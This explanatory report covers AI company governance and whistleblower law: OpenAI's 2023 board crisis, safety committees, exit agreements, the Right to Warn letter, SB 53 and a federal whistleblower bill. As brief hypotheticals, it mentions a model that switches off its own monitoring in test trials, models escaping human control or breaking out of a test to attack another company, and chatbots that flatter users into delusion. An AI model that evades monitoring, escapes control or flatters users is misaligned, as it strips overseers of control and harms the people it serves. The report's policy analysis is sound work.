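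This silence left others to explain the decision. The day after the removal, OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices, and called it a breakdown in communication. Employees had no evidence to challenge that account. They also had other reasons to want Altman back. Many liked working for him, and many owned shares they hoped to sell in a planned deal valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion. Toner added that some feared retaliation. A full explanation might not have persuaded them, but it would have given Altman's critics inside the company evidence to cite.

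Altman strongly disputes Toner's account. He said in May 2024 that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a modest research preview and had not expected it to become so popular, and that he had discussed release plans with the board. OpenAI said that Altman's ownership of the fund was a temporary arrangement in which he had no financial interest. Altman thought a research paper Toner had co-written had harmed the company, but he did apologise for how he had handled their dispute over it. Toner says he responded to the paper by lying to other directors to push her off the board.

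The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings. The lawyers found that the previous board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI returned Altman to the board.

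Toner and McCauley replied in *The Economist* that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify the conclusion and had not released the full report. The summary does not necessarily contradict Toner's account, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive who misreports how the company checks its models without believing that any particular product is unsafe. But outsiders cannot judge whether the misreporting happened as she describes, or how serious it was, because they have not seen the memo or the lawyers' full report.

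### What OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust can do now

OpenAI has since separated the power to dismiss the chief executive from the power to stop a model's release, which its Safety and Security Committee holds. In September 2024 OpenAI said that executives would brief the committee on the safety tests of major models, and that the committee could delay a launch until they had dealt with its concerns. The committee's authority became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business under conditions agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said the committee could demand safeguards, including halting a release that OpenAI's other rules would allow.

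The committee cannot remove Altman by itself. The commercial company's board oversees him, and the foundation appoints and can replace that board's members. So if Altman resisted the committee, its members would have to persuade the other foundation directors to act, much as Toner and her colleagues needed four of six votes in 2023. Neither OpenAI nor Jennings said the committee had a right to publish its findings or take them to a regulator on its own authority. The committee can receive appeals, such as the October 2026 letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, but receiving them does not give it the right to share them outside OpenAI.

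The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot directly halt a release, but Anthropic's 2023 announcement gave them the power to elect and remove directors. If the trustees learned that executives had hidden a dangerous test result, they could ask the directors to stop the release. If the four directors they had elected refused, the trustees could try to replace them with directors who would outvote the other three. But replacing directors might take weeks, and a company can release a model in an afternoon, so the model could be out before the new directors vote.

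In that announcement, Anthropic did not give the trust a right to publish concerns or report them to a regulator on its own authority. Anthropic's leaders may keep the trustees' advice private. Whether an individual director or trustee may lawfully speak out depends on that person's duties and contracts.

### Four levers compared

| Lever | What members need | Clearest case | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
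| Advice | A hearing before the company decides | Axon's board on face recognition and drones | Axon followed the first recommendation and abandoned consultation on the second |
| Publication | Information, and freedom to share it | DeepMind Health's reviewers | The company fixed many problems but did not explain its relationship with Google to the panel's satisfaction |
| Resignation | A reputation the company values | Nine members of Axon's board | Axon paused its plan, then returned to it with a weaker council |
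| Removal of executives | Enough votes, and enough support to make the decision last | OpenAI's directors | The chief executive returned within five days |

Advice is probably more effective than this record suggests. When an executive drops a bad idea after a meeting, nobody outside the company hears about it, whereas Axon's drones made the news. But advice works only while the company wants the adviser's approval. Smith had valued his board's approval for years, but within days of a massacre he decided to proceed without it.

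A board can publish without the company's agreement, but its freedom to do so has to be in place before a dispute begins. DeepMind's reviewers had this freedom and could embarrass the company with a security report, but they could not report what Alphabet kept from them. An annual report would be far too slow to warn about a model due out next week, and even five working days' notice could let the company launch first.

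Members can resign only once, and they lose their access when they do. That makes resignation a poor way to stop a particular release, unless the public already knows enough to be alarmed. It worked for a time at Axon because Smith had announced his plan, so the nine of 12 members who resigned could criticise it without revealing confidential information. An adviser who resigned over a confidential test result could say much less in public. It also mattered that so many resigned together, because Axon was left without a functioning board, whereas it could have replaced one member who left alone.

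At OpenAI, removing the chief executive failed faster than any other measure, though it looks like the strongest one a board can take. Toner and her colleagues had the votes but could not make their case to the people who had to accept the decision. A committee should find it easier to sustain a halt to a release, because it doesn't have to find a new chief executive or persuade 700 people to work for one. It may still have to defend the delay to executives and investors who want the model released, without being free to describe the test that worried its members.

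## What can a confidentiality agreement forbid?

Committee members and the engineers who ran a worrying test have usually signed a contract that forbids them to describe it in public. (Directors also owe the company a duty of confidence, whatever they have signed.) The basic contract is a non-disclosure agreement, in which someone promises not to share information it defines as confidential. AI companies have good reasons to ask for one, because a departing engineer may know how to copy a model worth billions of dollars or how to get past the safeguards that stop it from helping with a weapon. But most companies define confidential information broadly enough to include an embarrassing test result. If someone who has signed publishes the result, the company can sue for damages or ask a court to order them to stop.

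Confidentiality agreements can cover far more than trade secrets. Saunders's *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* describes trade secrets as information that another organisation could use to copy a system. Confidential information includes anything the company hasn't made public, such as internal discussions and details of safety systems that give it no competitive advantage. News that a model switched off its own monitoring in 6 of 40 trials would do little to help a competitor build one, but a typical agreement would still cover it.

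A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even when the critic uses only public information. Under a strict one, a former employee could not call the company's published safety report poor, though any stranger could. Some agreements also forbid signers from revealing that the agreement exists. The public then can't tell whether former employees are quiet because they have no complaints or because they signed an agreement.

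Companies can make severance and equity conditional on both promises. Severance is pay that an employer offers a departing employee, normally in return for a release, a promise not to sue over anything that happened in the job. The employer can put a non-disparagement clause in the same document. Equity, meaning shares or similar rights in the company, often makes up much of an AI researcher's pay. It vests over several years, meaning the employee earns it in instalments. Someone who leaves normally loses the unvested part and keeps the rest, unless the contract also lets the company cancel vested equity.

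### What it costs to refuse

Suppose an engineer has $2 million in vested equity and $900,000 in unvested equity. While she works at the company, the unvested equity gives her a reason to keep quiet, because she loses it if the company fires her. Once she decides to resign, she will lose that $900,000 whether or not she speaks.

On an employee's last day, the company offers her $150,000 in severance if she signs a release and a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Under ordinary terms, she loses only the severance if she refuses. If the company can also cancel the $2 million in vested equity she has already earned, she loses $2.15 million. If she signs, she keeps the money for now, but any later criticism could put the equity at risk and expose her to a claim for damages.

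A clause that a court might not enforce can still deter her. If her lawyer thinks the company has a 20% chance of persuading a court that it may take her $2 million in equity, her expected loss from speaking is $400,000, plus perhaps $100,000 in legal fees. Few people would pay that much to publish a letter, and the expected loss understates the risk, because she has a one in five chance of losing most of her savings.

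The company may not need to cancel anything, because employees of a private company can often sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. If it leaves her out, she can't sell her shares, which are worth $2 million on paper.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge the agreement. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, according to the passage that Willison (2024) quotes. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* dates the non-disparagement terms to 2017 or earlier and adds that signers accepted unlimited personal liability for any harm they later did to OpenAI's finances or reputation. In a message that Hasnain quotes from Vox, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that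 the equity provision dated from 2019. Both dates could be right if OpenAI added the equity provision after the non-disparagement terms.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned that spring and refused to sign the agreement. He wanted to stay free to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose equity worth far more than everything else his family owned. Most of his former colleagues had probably signed. Vox noted that almost no former employees were talking about OpenAI, so outsiders were speculating about why so many safety researchers were leaving.

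Sam Altman apologised the day after Vox's report. In a statement partly reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he "did not know this was happening". Vox then obtained company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity, and Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed some of them. His signature makes his account harder to accept, though it does not prove that he had read the clause. One letter, signed by Kwon, told departing employees that they had 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested units.

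On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. Quartz reported that former employees were automatically released except where the clause was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Those still bound may well have included senior staff with the most to tell.

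One former employee said they had already lost equity worth several times their family's net worth by refusing to sign, according to Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees*. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it had not cancelled any equity, unless the person had only been told to expect the loss. Either way, the threat had influenced people's decisions. After the reversal, former employees could call OpenAI reckless, but their ordinary duty of confidentiality still barred them from publishing the test results that had convinced them.

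### What United States law won't let a contract block

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with the agency's staff about a possible violation of securities law. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such communication, according to eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. The SEC (2011) adopted the rule after Congress created a programme to reward whistleblowers. The rule covers reports by directors and outside advisers as well as employees, and if a director contacts SEC staff, they may talk to the director without asking the company's lawyers. As an exception, companies may protect certain information about their legal representation, so an employee may not be free to hand over a lawyer's advice.

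A company might break securities law if it told investors that its models had passed safety tests they had failed, though a dangerous model does not in itself violate that law. An engineer could report the lie to the SEC despite her contract, but Rule 21F-17 would not protect her if she gave the same evidence to a journalist, Congress or a safety organisation such as METR.

The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015, against the engineering company KBR, which paid a $130,000 penalty, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Rule 21F-17 Violations*. KBR had required witnesses in internal investigations to get permission from its lawyers before discussing them with outsiders. The SEC objected to the wording but did not find that it had silenced anyone. *SEC enforcement actions under exchange act rule 21F-17* describes later cases about similar language in separation agreements. Bishop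 points out in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* that the rule's wording seems to cover anyone. In 2023 the SEC used the rule against Monolith Resources, a privately held company.

The KBR case made OpenAI's agreements look legally risky. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that insiders complained to the SEC about the agreements in July 2024, and that the agreements appeared to require staff to seek permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to bar such disclosures. If the insiders described the wording correctly, it probably broke Rule 21F-17 whatever OpenAI intended. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, also wrote to Altman about the agreements, according to Grassley's office. His AI Whistleblower Protection Act would stop employers from making staff waive its protections.

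Employees may now get less help from the SEC. The law firm Debevoise told clients in March, in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), that the agency has given less priority to enforcing Rule 21F-17. The firm still advised companies to check their severance agreements, codes of conduct and even training materials against the rule, partly because a future administration could be stricter.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows confidential reports to many more officials. A person can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, without liability under trade secret law, if she does so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law" (govinfo, *Economic espionage*). She can also include the secret in a court filing made under seal, which keeps it from the public. Grimes's *Immunity Granted for First Time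 Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes an early case in which a company complained that a manager it had dismissed had given trade secrets to her lawyer, and the court granted her immunity.

This immunity helps an engineer only if she suspects a violation of law, and much dangerous AI development is legal. California's SB 53 has narrowed that gap a little. For example, if a company fails to report an incident as SB 53 requires, she can tell a state official about the suspected violation, even if the danger itself was lawful. But the immunity does not excuse breaking into a colleague's files for evidence. It also covers only liability under trade secret law, so a company could still try to sue her for breach of contract.

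Any confidentiality agreement between an employer and an employee, contractor or consultant must mention the immunity or refer to a policy document that explains how to report suspected violations. This requirement probably covers an ethics board member who serves under a consulting contract, but perhaps not an unpaid volunteer. An employer that leaves out the notice cannot recover extra damages or legal fees if it sues that person under the act. It can still sue for ordinary damages, so the penalty is fairly mild.

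Some states go further and limit gagging clauses even when the employee speaks to someone other than an official. Since 2022 California has barred employers from using separation agreements to stop employees from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination and other conduct the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. A departing employee may therefore be able to tell a reporter about such acts. However, the law lets employers protect trade secrets, and it doesn't cover a lawful but dangerous product. California's SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to use contracts to stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to act. That rule doesn't cover reports to journalists or safety organisations.

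The table applies these rules to an engineer in California who has signed a non-disclosure agreement.

| Whom she tells | Rule 21F-17 | Trade secret immunity | California's limits on contracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC staff | Protects a report of a possible securities violation | Protects a confidential report of a suspected violation of law | Protect reports of unlawful workplace acts, and of catastrophic risk if SB 53 covers her |
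| The state's attorney general | No protection | Protects a confidential report of a suspected violation of law | Same as for SEC staff |
| Her own lawyer | No protection | Protects confidential disclosure to report or investigate a suspected violation | Protect information about unlawful workplace acts |
| A journalist | No protection | No protection | May protect information about unlawful workplace acts, but not trade secrets |
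| A safety organisation such as METR | No protection | No protection | Same as for a journalist |

A safety organisation such as METR may understand a strange test result better than any regulator, but the law treats a disclosure to it much like a disclosure to a newspaper. An engineer can talk freely to METR only if her employer allows it, and she may not know exactly what that permission covers.

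### The "Right to Warn" letter

Less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, and two were from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three prominent computer scientists, endorsed the letter.

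The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have little duty to share it, so the public depends on insiders. Confidentiality agreements stop those insiders from telling anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Ordinary whistleblower law doesn't help enough, they added, because it concentrates on illegal acts. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

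1. Make no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, enforce none, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with the same bodies or the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

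Companies have made the most progress on non-disparagement. OpenAI had already dropped its standard clause, except in mutual agreements. In October 2024 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that such clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clauses exist. But companies rarely publish their employment contracts, so outsiders can't easily check whether current terms match these promises.

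The terms of Google's contracts became public because people broke them. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned from Google DeepMind in London over the company's military work, told the BBC that she was "not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life". The same day Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who had resigned, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, he said it had no exemption for protected disclosures and that he had formally complained about it in September without result. Some current staff in Britain then checked their contracts and found the same wording.

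On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. Four days later a spokesperson said that new contracts no longer extended it past the end of employment, though new hires may still face a ban on criticism while they work there. Google has not said whether it will amend existing contracts. Current staff want it to remove the clause from them, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. They have good reason to ask, because an executive can withdraw an internal promise much more easily than a company can change a signed contract. One employee thought the company kept the clause "to basically intimidate people", although British law already voids such a clause where it would block a protected disclosure.

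Companies have adopted only part of the request for anonymous reporting. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous route to directors, but neither OpenAI's published channel nor Anthropic's forwards reports to a regulator or an independent organisation, as the signatories wanted. An employee can contact those bodies directly, but then relies on the legal protections described above.

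Open criticism is harder to judge, because companies can support it in a policy and discourage it in practice. Shortly after dismissing three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information, OpenAI said in October 2026 that staff debate safety every day and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (statement reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). One of the three, Mikita Balesni, says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denies sharing any intellectual property (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

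OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. Both could be partly true, because Balesni denies sharing intellectual property, while OpenAI accuses the three of mishandling "sensitive information", which can include much that is not intellectual property. Saunders had drawn nearly the same distinction in 2024. The letter's third principle would let staff discuss risks as long as they protected trade secrets, but a company that treats all internal information as sensitive can dismiss someone for doing so.

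None of the leading companies appears to have publicly accepted the principle that staff may publish confidential information as a last resort. Companies can object that any employee who loses an argument could claim the internal process had failed. The signatories tried to address this by agreeing that staff should use an anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists, and should never release confidential information unnecessarily. They consider a process adequate only if it reaches regulators and an independent organisation as well as the board. OpenAI's Integrity Line does not meet this standard, so the signatories could argue that OpenAI's employees are still entitled to go straight to the public, but OpenAI could dismiss anyone who did so.

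## What protection does United States law give people who report AI risks?

Most American employers can dismiss someone for almost any reason, or for none, unless a law forbids it, so an engineer who reports a worrying test result needs a law that covers her report. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, while private-company employees depend on laws about particular kinds of wrongdoing. Nuclear and airline safety whistleblowers have federal protection, as Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill* pointed out, but Congress has passed nothing similar for AI.

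Most of the older laws protect only people who report violations of the law, and many AI dangers involve no violation. For example, a company can lawfully train a model that switches off its own monitoring in 6 of 40 trials. An engineer who reports this may be right about the danger and still lose her job with no legal remedy.

### Three laws about broken laws

California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a suspected breach of any federal, state or local law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. She needs only reasonable cause for her suspicion, and the law protects her even if making such reports is part of her job. If her employer punishes her within 90 days of the report, the court presumes retaliation until the employer rebuts it. The section does not cover a report about an AI risk unless she suspects that the company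 broke a law.

California's SB 53 created a few more legal duties whose violation employees can report under section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. Since January 2026, a frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models, and a large one must follow the safety framework it publishes. If a large developer's framework promises to investigate every monitoring failure before a launch and the company skips an investigation, any employee who reports this can rely on section 1102.5. The employee probably couldn't rely on it if the framework made no such promise.

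The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud or breaches of Securities and Exchange Commission rules to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that a dismissed employee has to prove that her report contributed to the dismissal, but not that her employer meant to punish her.

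The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, offers whistleblowers double back pay if their employer retaliates, and the SEC can give them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a large case. The Act also covers private companies. However, the Supreme Court decided in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the Act's ban on retaliation covers only people who reported to the SEC. If an engineer tells only her manager that the company lied to investors and he fires her for it, Dodd-Frank doesn't protect her. This is a serious gap, because most successful SEC whistleblowers report inside the company first.

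### How a stock-market listing changes things

Anthropic's staff gained the protection of Sarbanes-Oxley when the company listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Before that, an engineer who told only her manager about a lie to investors had to rely mainly on state law, but now she also has a federal claim.

A listed company also makes many more statements to investors that an engineer might know to be false. For example, it might claim in its annual report that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release. The SEC has already settled cases against two investment advisers that exaggerated their use of AI, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

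A listing helps an engineer much less when the company discloses the risk. If the prospectus warns that models may escape human control, the engineer can't easily argue that the company hid that risk from investors. Company lawyers therefore have a strong reason to put alarming warnings in the prospectus. A company can still mislead investors by describing an event as a possibility after it has happened, so an engineer who knows of an actual escape has a better case than one who only fears it.

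Employees of companies that sell to the government can also use the False Claims Act. It lets an employee sue on behalf of the United States if her company defrauds it, and she may receive part of what the government recovers. An AI company that lied about safety tests to win a federal contract could face such a suit. As with Sarbanes-Oxley, the employee has to show deception, so the Act would not cover a company that sold a dangerous model but was honest about it.

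### What SB 53 adds

SB 53 protects some people who report a danger even if the company has broken no law. Its ban on retaliation protects only a "covered employee", meaning an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, if either results in death or injury. An engineer who tests whether models evade their monitoring almost certainly qualifies, but a salesperson who overhears her describing the results does not.

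The covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The threshold of deaths, injuries or damage for a catastrophic risk is the same as for internal reports. She can report before any harm occurs, but to use the second ground she has to connect her test result to harm on that scale. She might be able to do that if 6 of 40 trials failed in a model that could run cyberattacks unaided, but she would struggle if the model only sorted photographs.

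A covered employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives reports of critical safety incidents. An employee who reports a violation of law to the office can rely on section 1102.5. If she reports a danger that breaks no law, neither provision clearly protects her, so she would be safer reporting it to the attorney general.

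The burden of proof favours employees. If an engineer reports a catastrophic risk in March and the company dismisses her in May, citing poor performance, she first has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. Suspicious timing and a manager's angry email could be enough. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Written complaints about missed deadlines would help the company if they dated from January, but would help her if they began in April, after her report.

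The remedies are more limited. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. When deciding whether to issue the order, the court must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. An employee who wins can also recover her legal fees. But this section of the law does not list back pay or damages, so she would probably have to seek them under other California law.

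### Does it protect too few people?

In July 2026 the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a policy think tank, published *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for lawmakers. The guide recommends protecting everyone involved in AI development, including contractors, applicants, former employees and people who work for outside evaluators. It also recommends protecting relatives and co-workers whom a company might punish to deter a whistleblower.

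SB 53 protects none of these groups as such. An outside tester who finds that a model can help make a weapon may know more about the danger than any of the developer's employees, but she is not an employee herself. SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used a wider definition that would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm.

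The best defence of the narrower rule is that section 1102.5 already protects other employees who report violations of the law, including SB 53, so the salesperson can report that the company lied about its safety tests. Safety staff are also the most likely to understand a strange result, and limiting the rule to them gives companies less reason to fear a lawsuit whenever they dismiss someone who once complained about AI. This defence works for lies and broken promises but not for lawful dangers, which were the reason for writing a new rule. An engineer on a product team could see a model behave dangerously months before the safety team does, and SB 53 would not protect her if she reported it.

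Ganz and Koch also object that SB 53 protects reports of danger only when the harm would arise from a cause the statute lists. They would protect reports of any danger to the public. It is hard to see what the list achieves in whistleblower protection, since an engineer's warning is especially useful when it concerns a kind of danger nobody thought to list. Lawmakers may need precise categories for a different purpose, which is to decide which incidents a company must report to the state.

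### New York, Connecticut and Illinois

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees who report any activity they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the activity is legal. It applies to employers in general and covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Ganz and Koch recommend it as a model.

The difference matters most for harms that affect people one at a time. Legal 500 cites chatbots that flatter users and encourage their delusions, which can contribute to mental health crises. Under SB 53, an engineer who reported this would have to link it to a single catastrophe. In New York, she would only have to show that the danger was substantial and specific, and she wouldn't have to work on the safety team.

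New York normally protects an employee who goes to a public body only if she has first made a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and given the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip this step in some cases, for example if the danger is imminent and serious or if she reasonably expects her supervisor to destroy evidence. Someone who emails the state without telling her manager could therefore lose her protection, even if everything in the email is true.

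In September 2026 New York's attorney general called for tips about AI risks and offered a portal for sending them. This gives insiders an obvious place to report, and the office can investigate what they send. But section 740 still applies, so before sending a tip, an employee should check whether she has to warn her employer. A worker in another state can't assume that New York's law covers her.

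Connecticut's general whistleblower statute, section 31-51m, is much narrower. It protects an employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a public body, so it does not cover an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law, or one who reports a crime only to her manager.

Illinois, like New York, protects more than reports of legal violations. Since January 2025, its Whistleblower Act has protected employees who report, in good faith, what they believe to be a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. They can report to a government agency, a supervisor, an officer or a board member. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only state that protects more than reports of legal violations, so they understate how far some other states have moved. Still, many frontier AI employees work in California, where the wider standard doesn't apply.

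### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would set a national minimum of protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. If a company left its newest model's files on a poorly protected server, an engineer could report it without estimating how many people a thief might hurt. The definition would not cover a model that breaks out of a test and attacks another company, unless the same lapse also let someone copy the model.

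An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues call the bill's protection for people who report dangers that break no law its defining feature, and they point out that federal law has used the phrase "substantial and specific" for decades. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was, a test that a government employee can meet without predicting a catastrophe.

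The U.S. Senate text is a little narrower than its supporters suggest, because the engineer has to report a bad response to a danger, not merely the danger. If she emails a regulator on the day of the test, before her managers have seen the result, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond. She would have a stronger claim after her research lead cut the finding from his summary. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

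The bill also omits violations of state law. If a company breaks a promise in its published framework, it may violate SB 53 without violating any federal law. A contractor who reported this would need to argue that the company had also responded badly to a substantial danger. Ganz and Koch recommend covering both state and federal law, partly because existing state laws often leave contractors out.

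The bill would protect whistleblowers who report to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the attorney general or any member of Congress, as well as those who tell a supervisor or someone else inside the company with the power to act. It protects only a "lawful act", so it would not excuse stealing a colleague's password to find evidence.

A whistleblower who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, she could go to federal court and ask for a jury. The burden of proof would be the same as under SB 53. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs.

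The bill's ban on waivers would also cover agreements to go to arbitration first. Arbitration is a private hearing that usually produces no public judgment, so a company that loses can often keep the dispute quiet.

An employee probably has only 90 days to file her first complaint under the bill, although Legal 500 describes the time limit as six years. The bill allows a lawsuit within six years of the retaliation or three years after the employee learned the relevant facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. But she must first complain to the Department of Labor, and the bill takes its procedure for that complaint from an aviation safety law, which allows only 90 days. Unless Congress adds a longer deadline, an engineer who spends four months looking for a lawyer could lose her claim.

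The table compares the bill with the laws already in force.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they must report | Who may receive the report | Main remedies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California section 1102.5 | Employees | A suspected breach of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Lost pay, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Employees of listed companies and some of their contractors | Suspected fraud or a breach of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors, colleagues who can investigate | Reinstatement, back pay, legal costs |
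| Dodd-Frank | People who report to the SEC | A suspected breach of securities law | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal costs |
| SB 53 | Safety staff at frontier developers | A catastrophic risk or a breach of the transparency rules | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can act | Court order, legal fees |
| New York section 740 | Employees and independent contractors | A breach of law or a substantial and specific danger | Supervisors, then public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees, sometimes punitive damages |
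| Connecticut section 31-51m | Employees | A suspected breach of law | Public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | A breach of law or a substantial and specific danger | Government agencies, supervisors, officers, board members | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees |
| Federal AI bill (not law) | Employees and independent contractors | A security lapse, a breach of federal law or a bad response to a danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, colleagues who can act | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

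Neither published account of the emails suggests that OpenAI fired the two employees who warned executives about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face breach. If it had, their protection would have depended heavily on the wording of each law. Under SB 53, they would have needed safety jobs and reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe. Under section 1102.5, they would have needed to suspect a violation of the law. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that current law might not protect a similar employee who warns the government before the breach. The federal bill would have suited the two employees much better because they were complaining about a poor response to a risk, but they would still have had to show that the danger was substantial and specific.

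### Why Congress has not passed it

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has had broad support but no final vote. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, chaired by Bill Cassidy. Senator Grassley chairs a different committee, Judiciary, so he could not schedule a vote in Cassidy's committee himself. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reported that 22 groups had written to Cassidy in favour of the bill.

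In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence bill every year, so it often carries measures that might never get a vote of their own. Sayidali and colleagues say this version extended protection to contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered independent contractors.

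The defence bill then stalled for reasons unrelated to whistleblowers. On 14 July a motion to begin debate in the Senate failed 50–46, short of the 60 votes it needed. Democrats objected to President Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the bill's overall cost, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. By early November the Senate had not begun debate, so it had not voted on the amendment.

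In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill faster by asking the Senate for unanimous consent. Any senator can block a bill under this procedure, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains in covering a different bill. The attempt did not produce a law, and Legal 500 does not name a senator who objected. Any objector's identity matters because a sponsor can sometimes change a bill to satisfy one colleague. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

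Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders were still finishing the defence bill in early December and expected to release it within days. They had agreed to attach three measures on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Eastland does not mention the whistleblower amendment, but her article is about exports to China, so the omission is not evidence that the amendment was dropped.

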